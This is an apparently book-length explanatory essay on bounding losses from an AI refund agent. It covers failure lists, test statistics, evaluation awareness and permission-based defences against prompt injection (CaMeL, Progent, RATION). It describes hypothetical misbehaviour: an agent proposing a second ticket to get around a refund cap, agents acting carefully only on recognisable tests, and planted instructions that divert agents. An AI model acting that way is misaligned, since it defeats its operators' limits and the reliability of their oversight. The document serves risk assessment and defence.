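The refund agent stops after 20 calls, so if messages have a maximum length, it has a finite number of possible inputs and outputs. Somebody could in principle check them all, so the theorem is not the main obstacle here, but there are far too many to check in practice. Even a perfect analysis of the program could not settle whether a $150 refund is a loss, because that depends on whether the customer's kettle really arrived broken, a fact the program does not contain.

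An engineer can avoid much of the problem by proving something about the short piece of code that limits refunds, instead of about the agent. The proof gives the retailer a firm limit on refunds, but it does not complete the list of scenarios, because it does not use a list.

### Why search makes omissions worse

A valve in a chemical plant is no more likely to fail because analysts left that failure off their list. A list that covers most faults of this kind therefore covers most of the risk, unless the missing ones are unusually severe. But people who want money from the retailer look for the failures that the list omits.

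Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of false story that might persuade the refund agent, and the retailer has listed and blocked 990 of them. It receives 40 false claims a day. If claimants choose their stories at random and learn nothing from the results, 1% of the claims succeed, and at $200 each the average loss is

40 × 0.01 × $200 = $80 a day.

A claimant who gets a refund can reuse the same story and tell other people about it. At 40 attempts a day, somebody will find a story the list doesn't cover after two and a half days on average. If everyone then switches to that story, the loss is $8,000 a day. The list is 99% complete whether or not claimants search for gaps, but the daily loss becomes a hundred times larger when they do.

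The agent can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose it has instructions to leave customers satisfied, and a customer's $350 coffee machine arrives broken. The code caps refunds at $200 per ticket. The agent might refund $200 and then email the customer to suggest opening a second ticket for the remaining $150. The retailer listed duplicate refunds as something customers caused, so its estimate does not include duplicates that the agent recommends. An agent can do this without malice if it keeps trying until something works. Since the retailer has blocked every route it thought of, the agent can only succeed by a route the retailer did not anticipate.

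How much a list's omissions matter depends on how hard the system or the attacker searches and how much each attempt reveals. An agent that misreads an order number is not searching for anything, so omitting that kind of error is no worse than it would be for an ordinary machine. A fraudster who gets a vague refusal and cannot try again learns very little.

An organisation can update its list after every incident, and in the example this works well. Suppose the retailer notices each successful story after one day and blocks it. The first open story takes about 100 attempts to find, but the last takes about 1,000, because only one of the 1,000 stories still works. The retailer closes all ten gaps after about twelve weeks and $80,000 in losses.

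That result depends on several generous assumptions. It assumes that the set of stories is fixed, but a new model or tool might make blocked stories work again. It assumes that the retailer notices each fraud within a day, but a successful fraud looks exactly like good service in the retailer's records. It also assumes that the retailer can afford $80,000 to complete its list. If a loss must not happen even once, learning from incidents is no use.

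### What AI developers leave off their lists

Some developers of the most capable AI models worry about losses of that kind, including AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Several have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying, assessing and reducing such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 100% if it meets the highest standard.

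All twelve frameworks scored between 0% and 10% on commitments to identify previously unknown kinds of risk. Amazon and G42, an Emirati technology company, indicate that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve companies describes a process for discovering categories of risk it has not already named. Most monitor two to four categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

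Cohere says it excludes risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves because research into their likelihood is methodologically immature. This may be a fair view of the research, but leaving a risk out of an assessment counts it as zero, as happened with the retailer's unpriced leaks.

The commitments to update the lists are not much stronger. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for explaining how the company would add a newly discovered risk to its models of how harm could occur. Meta scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to designing new tests when it identifies new threats. But its process begins only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss a model that makes an attack much easier without completing it.

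These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to G42's framework. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

Developers' tests have a similar gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems, and sorted them by how well the risks being tested were already known and understood.

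| What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, using predefined tests | 170 |
| New examples of risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand | 33 |
| Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Some of this imbalance arises because developers use benchmarks to compare systems on the same questions, and a fixed set of questions is badly suited to finding surprises. The two exceptions suggest that a more open search can be productive. One used language models to write the tests, and the other put several agents together. According to Yu and colleagues, such methods can reveal problems that people did not anticipate, including behaviour that gets worse as models grow and groups of agents that copy one another.

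A simpler improvement is to state what a list leaves out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they cover. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, wrote that an analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. The retailer could add a line under its table saying that the $1,320 excludes leaks of customer details. The estimate would be no more complete, but an approver would be less likely to mistake it for the whole risk.

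## What testing and experience in use can bound

An assessor who cannot list every failure can instead run the system many times, count the failures and infer a limit on how often they occur, whatever their causes.

### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent on 3,000 test tickets and finds no failures. If the agent fails on each ticket with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean tickets in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run unlikely, so the retailer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

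(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean tickets the upper limit is 0.1%, so an agent that handles 2,000 tickets a day could still average two failures a day. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

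When a test produces failures, the assessor can use the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit. This is the largest p at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, includes a proof that the limit holds at the stated confidence for independent trials. One failure in 3,000 tickets raises the retailer's limit from 0.1% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

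The retailer can use the same calculation to get the shares it needed when it sorted tickets by the amount wrongly paid. Suppose staff audit 2,000 tickets and find 28 with up to $50 wrongly paid and four with more. The upper limits on the two shares are just under 2% and 0.5%, the figures used to calculate the $4,000 limit on the average daily loss. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the retailer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

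### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

To show that the agent fails at most once a year, or once in 730,000 tickets, the retailer would need about 2.2 million tests without a failure, which is three years of traffic. It could finish sooner by running many copies of the agent at once, but somebody would still have to decide whether each refund was right. At two minutes per ticket, that would take 73,000 hours.

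Aircraft software has to meet far stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one unit would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and testers running 10,000 units together would wait 114 years for the first one. The requirement is reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even a rate of one failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

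Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with one program's test data. The program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except another long run without failure.

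They also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it lasts a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 3,000 clean tickets, the refund agent is as likely as not to fail within the next 3,000, which is a day and a half of work. An observer who already has strong evidence can expect more, but the testing then contributes little. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours at the start.

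Such belief could come from a supplier's good record. If the supplier's last ten models all met the required standard, and the assessor knows nothing else, the same kind of calculation gives the next model an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and so a risk of about 8% of falling short, even on the generous assumption that the new model resembles the old ones.

Other engineers can avoid some of this testing by testing their designs under excess load, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Software has no equivalent, because a small change in the input can change the output completely. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

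### Estimating behaviour that nobody has seen

The retailer may also want to know how often the agent will do something new, whether or not it is a failure. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. If N₁ is the number of kinds of behaviour that appear exactly once in a sample of n, then

P(the next behaviour is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / n.

The reason is that a ticket's kind of behaviour is missing from the rest of the sample only if that kind appeared once. So N₁ of the n tickets would have looked new to somebody who had seen all the others, and the next ticket is in almost the same position.

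Suppose the retailer sorts 3,000 tickets by the order of the agent's tool calls and finds 40 different sequences, 12 of which occur only once. The estimated share of new tickets that will follow a sequence not in the sample is 12/3,000, or 0.4%, which is about eight tickets a day. Most will probably be harmless. Since the code limits refunds to $200 per ticket, these tickets can add at most about $1,600 a day in wrong refunds if the estimate is right.

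However, the result depends on how the retailer defines a kind of behaviour. If it sorts tickets by the exact wording of the emails, nearly every ticket is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. The estimate is also not an upper limit. It is zero if no sequence occurs exactly once, even though the agent could still do something new tomorrow.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

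The rule of three uses only whether the system failed each test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million attempts, and that probability is useful information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for a small set of requests and used the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

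The method used by Jones and colleagues assumes that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two-thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then succeed about once in 60 attempts. Yet a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably have seen none succeed. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

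The researchers used a language model to write requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. On average, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

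These results are useful for deciding which risks need attention, but the forecasts are too low a third of the time, so they are not upper limits. Jones and colleagues tested models from 2024. They drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when what users ask changes.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability that a single request produces a harmful answer using fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around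 one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that the probability is no higher than that by sampling the original model takes 30,000 samples with no harmful answers.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, which the retailer may not have. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers, not agents that take many steps.

Estimates for even rarer events can be badly wrong in either direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when a missed risk is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is for an assessor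 who needs an upper limit.

### What the limits assume

The rule of three assumes that the results from the 3,000 tickets are independent. If staff wrote 30 messages and made 100 variants of each, and the variants always succeed or fail together, the retailer has only 30 independent results and its limit is about 10%. Memory that the agent carries from ticket to ticket links the results in a similar way. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that runs of language-model agents violate the standard assumption of independent trials from one unchanging source. It discusses alternatives, including limits that stay valid no matter when the tester stops, but none that deals with changing behaviour, mixed components and failures with a shared cause all at once.

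The mix of work in testing also has to match the mix in use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test tickets were in Spanish. None failed, but 30 tickets without a failure only bound the failure rate in Spanish at about 10%. If the retailer expands into Mexico and half its tickets are then in Spanish, the agent could make nearly 100 mistakes a day. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

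Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor that reflects how much the assessor trusts the simulation. If a test produces no failures, multiplying the observed rate still gives zero, so the retailer should multiply the upper limit instead. A factor of five would raise that limit from 0.1% to 0.5%, or ten failures a day. The choice of five is a judgement, because the test doesn't measure how much it differed from real use.

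An attacker deliberately changes the mix of inputs an agent receives. If one message in ten million tricks the agent, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can send it 50 times a day. Even harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in eight million attempts, but did so 28% of the time for one of the 25 rewordings.

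A system may also behave differently when something about the situation shows that it is a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only then. An AI model can learn in training to respond differently to inputs that look like tests, without anyone deliberately programming it to. The refund agent's test tickets, for example, might be recognizable because they have customers called "Test User" and order numbers that run in sequence.

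If the agent is always careful on tickets that look like tests, the retailer can't learn from those tickets how it behaves on others. Suppose the agent can recognise 90% of the 3,000 test tickets. Then only 300 are informative, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. The retailer doesn't know the actual percentage and can't reliably find out by asking the model. The retailer can make the tests more realistic by copying real tickets, or audit a random sample of live tickets after the agent has handled them. The audit avoids the problem as long as nothing in a live ticket indicates whether staff will check it.

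Finally, the limit depends on how many failures the reviewers notice. If they catch only half of the wrong refunds, 3,000 tickets that look clean support a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%. The retailer can measure how many they catch by adding refunds it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers find. Many developers use a language model as the reviewer because it is cheaper than a person. Reid and colleagues recommend checking such a judge against human reviewers, and checking it again whenever the system or the judge changes. In their 2026 report, they warn that a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. The retailer's judge might accept the same false story that the refund agent accepted, and the log would then record the wrong refund as correct.

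### Why a capability is easier to find than to rule out

One successful attempt proves that a system can do something, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the tester may have chosen the wrong words, provided the wrong tools or given up too soon. For example, if testers try 500 messages and none makes the refund agent reveal another customer's address, a different message still might.

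Testing too few answers to each request can miss many of the requests that lead to harmful ones. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Sampling more answers could also change how models ranked. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than a rival on single answers but did worse after many.

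Testers can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, which Reid and colleagues consider better suited to rare, severe failures than repeating ordinary runs. But Jones and colleagues note that testers can search in the wrong place and miss a behaviour, or find an example so unusual that no user would produce it. A successful search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, and an unsuccessful one does not put an upper limit on the failure rate.

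Deploying an agent can also make earlier tests less relevant. The retailer's test tickets came from customers who expected a person to read them. Once customers learn that an agent decides, some will write their claims to suit it, and a few will use their own agents to write them. Reid and colleagues describe the same difficulty in systems of several agents, where the agents adapt to one another and alter their shared environment. They conclude that what developers test beforehand differs widely from what happens in use.

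To narrow the gap, the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues recommends moving in stages from simulations to an isolated copy of the real system, then a small pilot, and then full use with monitoring. Each stage is more realistic but exposes the organisation to more harm. A pilot can also hide problems, because organisations usually supervise it more closely than the finished system.

### Judging an agent like an apprentice

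The proposal to treat an agent like an apprentice extends this approach. The organisation would give the agent limited work at first and allow it more as its record improves, rather than making a single decision before deployment.

The retailer could begin with a $20 limit on refunds. After 3,000 tickets without a failure, the agent might still fail twice a day and lose the retailer up to $40. After 30,000, which takes 15 days, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01%, or one failure every five days. The retailer could then raise the refund limit to $200 and still lose no more than $40 a day on average, if the failure rate stays the same.

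The record comes from actual customers, which is an advantage over a laboratory test. It also grows quickly, since the agent handles more tickets in a day than a human apprentice might see in a month. But the retailer has to count every error that a supervisor corrected as a failure, or the record will show how well the agent and supervisor work together rather than how well the agent works alone. And 30,000 small refunds are weak evidence about large ones, because a $200 limit gives fraudsters ten times as much to gain from finding a false claim that works.

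The agent differs from a human apprentice in two other ways. If the supplier replaces the model, the retailer has in effect hired somebody new. If the retailer runs 50 copies of the agent, they share the same weaknesses, so one successful trick may work on all of them. An apprenticeship, like learning from incidents, also doesn't help with a loss that must not happen even once.

Reid and colleagues' objection that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable does not undermine the statistics. Engineers learn how often a valve fails by counting failures, though nobody can punish a valve. Answerability matters when the organisation wants to trust the agent beyond its record. A shop assistant who has handled small sums honestly also has a job and a reputation to lose, which is a reason to expect honesty with larger ones. The retailer's AI agent has neither to lose, so the retailer lacks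 this reason to trust it with more.

Answerability also determines who pays when something goes wrong. The agent can't compensate a customer whose details it leaked, so the retailer or, if the contract allows, the supplier must pay, even if the agent has a good record. The people who extend the agent's permissions should be those who will have to answer for the result.

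## How limits on permissions bound a system nobody can predict

Code outside the model limits each refund to $200, so the retailer doesn't need a record of the agent's past work to know the most that one wrong refund can cost. Under a permission constraint like this, an assessor has to work out what the worst permitted sequence of actions could do, rather than predict what the agent will do.

### The worst permitted day

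Under a permission constraint, the set S in an absolute bound contains every sequence of actions that the enforcement mechanism lets through. The limit L is the loss ℓ(b) from the most harmful of them:

L = max ℓ(b), over all permitted sequences b.

The assessor doesn't have to examine the refund agent's 1.5 trillion possible sequences one by one, because none of them can pay out more than $200. With 2,000 tickets a day, the agent can pay out at most

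2,000 × $200 = $400,000 a day,

if each refund counts towards the day its ticket arrived. This limit holds even if the model misreads every message, the supplier replaces the model overnight, or a fraudster controls every word the agent produces. It does depend on the number of tickets. If 2,000 is only the busiest day so far, a fraudster could open 10,000 tickets and raise the limit to $2 million, so the retailer has to enforce the 2,000 as well.

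The retailer's scenario table gave a loss of $1,320 a day, about 300 times less than $400,000. Both figures can be right, because $1,320 is the estimated average loss from three kinds of mistake, while $400,000 is the most the retailer could lose in a day from mistakes of any kind.

The larger figure is more useful for some decisions than others. It tells a company with $50 million in the bank that wrong refunds can't ruin it in a day, and a shop with $300,000 that they could. It is of little use to an approver who wants to keep daily losses below $10,000, because it is 40 times that amount and would be the same however careful the model was. To reach $10,000 by lowering the limit on each refund, the retailer would have to set it at $5, and the agent could no longer pay the $35 due on a simple ticket. A cap on the day's total payout would interfere less with ordinary refunds, but it would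 be a limit on an outcome rather than on an action.

The $400,000 also covers only refunds. The agent could still email one customer's details to another, and bounding that loss takes different permissions.

### Giving an agent only what its task needs

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. The refund agent needs to read only the orders of the customer whose ticket is open, and to email only that customer. If code enforces both restrictions and the agent keeps no notes between tickets, the worst it can do with the email tool is send customers their own details or a badly worded reply.

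IMDA applies the same principle to people who delegate work to agents. It recommends that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and that an agent's authority should expire and not be transferable.

Security engineers call the part that enforces such rules a reference monitor. The idea dates from a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which set three requirements. The monitor must check every access, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The retailer's refund code is small enough, since four cases cover everything it does. To meet the other two requirements, the retailer has to keep the password for its payment service inside that code. An agent that could read the password could bypass the $200 limit by paying people directly.

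A monitor can work from a deny-list, which names the actions to block, or an allow-list, which names the actions to let through. A deny-list is a list of failure scenarios, so it misses any that nobody thought to include. If the retailer blocks emails to 500 addresses that fraudsters have used, an email to a fraudster's new address still gets through. If the retailer instead allows email only to the address on the ticket, the monitor blocks the new address automatically. Omissions from an allow-list leave some legitimate tasks unfinished, such as when a customer asks for a reply at a second address. IMDA similarly recommends that the system refuse an action if the person who should approve it is unreachable.

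Permissions can belong to an identity or to a token. If the agent logs in with an account that can open every order, a message saying "look up order 4471" may be enough to make it open a stranger's order. The agent could instead need a capability for each order. Computer scientists have used this term since the 1960s for an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. When a ticket arrives, the harness could issue tokens for the sender's own orders. The sender could still guess the number 4471, since order numbers run in sequence, but the agent couldn't open that order without its token, which is too long and random to guess.

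One of IMDA's case studies describes a similar approach. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, limits expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. With salaries of $500,000 and a 5% margin, for example, at most $525,000 could leave the account, and the company would know this before the agent started. The agent also receives only reference codes instead of salary figures or bank details, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal them. The description comes from the company, and IMDA reports no independent test of it.

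### Limits in code and instructions in a prompt

Writing "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions instead would not create a permission constraint. The model receives the instruction and the customer's message as one stream of text, and either can influence its output. The agent would usually comply, but it could still refund as much as the payment service accepts.

IMDA advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits for this reason. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block the call at the tool. If the agent has to follow a procedure, its steps should be built into the software in order. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where another model may be the best available check. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review.

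An experiment from 2025 shows how far an agent's knowledge of a risk can be from its behaviour. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They then gave nine models three tests based on those runs:

- When the researchers described the situation in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, every model answered correctly more than 98% of the time.
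- When the models read the full record of the run, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases.
- When the models took over just before the risky action, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

The first two tests overstate what the models understood, because every case was risky and a model that called everything risky would have had a perfect score. The third test is harsh, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. A language model judged its results. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

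The experiment is more informative about prompts. Adding detailed safety instructions raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o acted safely from 9% to 54%, and the share for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 16% to 69%. Having a second copy of the model check each proposed action raised these figures to 72% and 78%. Even the best combination of model and checker left about a fifth of the cases unsafe. Similarly, telling the refund agent to ask for photographs could lower the $1,320 average, but it would not change the $400,000 limit.

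### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Code can't enforce every rule either. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch one run of a program, step by step, and stop it before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation shows at a definite point. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that

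every possible continuation of τ also breaks the rule.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. "No refund above $200" is one, because the agent breaks the rule when it requests a larger refund, and nothing later can undo the violation. "At most one refund per ticket" is also a safety property, although the monitor has to keep a record of earlier refunds to enforce it.

The rule "every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because the monitor can never be sure that the agent has broken it. However long a customer has waited, the reply might still come. The retailer could set a 24-hour deadline, which would give the violation a definite time, but stopping the agent at that moment would not send the reply.

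Engineers can check some of these rules before a run begins. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) consider a security team that requires an agent to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. Their software turns the agent's written plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. If some path leaves a ticket open, the software reports it to the model, which can repair the plan. This is consistent with Schneider's result because the software examines all the paths in advance instead of watching one as the agent follows it.

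Secrecy is a harder case. Suppose the refund agent has seen Ben's order and then writes to Anna, "Refunds take five days." The email looks harmless. But if the agent would have written "three days" had Ben ordered something cheaper, the email reveals something about Ben's order. Nobody can discover this by watching the one run. They would have to compare it with another run in which only Ben's order was different. With a for everything Anna is entitled to know and b for Ben's data, secrecy requires

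output(a, b₁) = output(a, b₂) for every pair b₁, b₂.

This condition, called noninterference, concerns pairs of runs, so Schneider's monitor cannot enforce it. A similar condition applies to untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical model of programs that call language models, and proves that changing data labelled as untrusted cannot change any value the program treats as trusted.

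In practice, engineers enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. They label secret or untrusted values, copy the label to everything computed from them, and block labelled values at certain tools. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. The rule blocks some harmless actions, because a value can carry a label without revealing anything. It also suits an ordinary agent poorly, because the agent's model reads everything into one context. Once the refund agent had read Ben's order, every later email would have to carry Ben's label.

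### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, a "privileged" model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and extracts particular facts from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

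The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike the older tokens of that name, they describe data and don't grant access. For each tool, people write a Python function that checks the arguments and their tags before every call, then allows or denies it.

For the refund agent, the trusted request has to be the retailer's standing instruction, because an attacker could write the customer's message. The plan might be to extract an order number and the reason for the complaint, read the order, pay a refund if the reason qualifies, and send a confirmation. If a message includes "also refund order 9920", the privileged model never receives that instruction, so it adds no step to the plan. The message can only change the extracted values. If it changes the order number to 9920, the policy function can refuse the refund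 because that order belongs to somebody else.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes between protecting the sequence of calls and protecting the data that passes through it. The two-model design alone protects only the sequence. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken, the extracted reason changes to "damaged" and the plan pays out as written. No tag can show that the claim is false, so the bound for that ticket is still $200.

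Planning first also rules out some useful work. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the steps are in the untrusted text, so the privileged model can't plan them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a short paper from a security company, adds that an organisation with hundreds of tools would have to maintain hundreds of policy functions, which may become inconsistent. It also notes that information can leak even if no tagged value reaches a forbidden tool. For example, if a plan contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the visits.

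### Progent: permissions that shrink

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a check between it and its tools. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For a simple ticket, the rules might be:

- allow reading an order if its number is 4471
- allow a refund if the order is 4471 and the amount is at most $35
- allow email if the recipient is the address on the ticket

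The software checks the "forbid" rules first, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. It then returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any untrusted text. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. Reading order 4471 might reveal a price of $28, and the model could lower the refund limit to match. But the order's notes might also contain a planted instruction that persuades the model to allow refunds on every order. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

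A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any change that would do more than shrink the agent's permissions needs approval, so between approvals they can only shrink, whatever text the agent reads. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of the proposed changes would have needed approval.

The proof doesn't show that the first policy was good. If the language model allowed refunds of up to $5,000 at the start, the agent could keep that permission throughout. The retailer can guard against this with a fixed, human-written rule forbidding refunds above $200, because Progent lets such rules override anything the model writes. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes in hand-written policies too. Progent also doesn't check the text an agent produces.

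Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and email while encountering planted instructions meant to divert them. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The researchers approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check could not block anything. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well the model wrote policies. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

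### RATION: counting as well as checking

A Progent rule applies to one call at a time. It can cap each refund at $200, but by itself it can't count how many refunds the agent has paid. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

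RATION combines limits stated in the user's request with limits derived from earlier runs of similar tasks. A language model extracts the stated limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum for each transfer, or a maximum number of emails for the whole task. The earlier runs provide a list of allowed tools and three thresholds, for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within. Ordinary code then checks every call and keeps the counts.

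Only some of these limits can support a bound. If a call would break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool, RATION blocks it. If a call would pass a threshold, RATION pauses the agent, prompts it to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. The thresholds can therefore interrupt an attack, but they don't set a maximum. An agent that starts with a threshold of four changes and proceeds after each pause would have a threshold of about 30 after five pauses.

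The explicit limits also accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks in the tests. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require agents to plan from what they find along the way, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence. Explicit limits reduced this to 9.1%, adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4%.

### The cost in completed tasks

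Du and colleagues ran all three systems on four benchmarks: AgentDojo, AgentDyn, DTap and ASB. DTap covers 14 kinds of work and includes attacks that another AI agent devised, and ASB has ten scenarios. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
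| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 62.5% | 0.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| | Completed tasks | 86.0% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 83.6% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 53.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| | Completed tasks | 68.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| DTap | Successful attacks | 38.7% | 28.4% | 31.1% | 16.5% |
| | Completed tasks | 80.7% | 68.7% | 77.1% | 80.4% |
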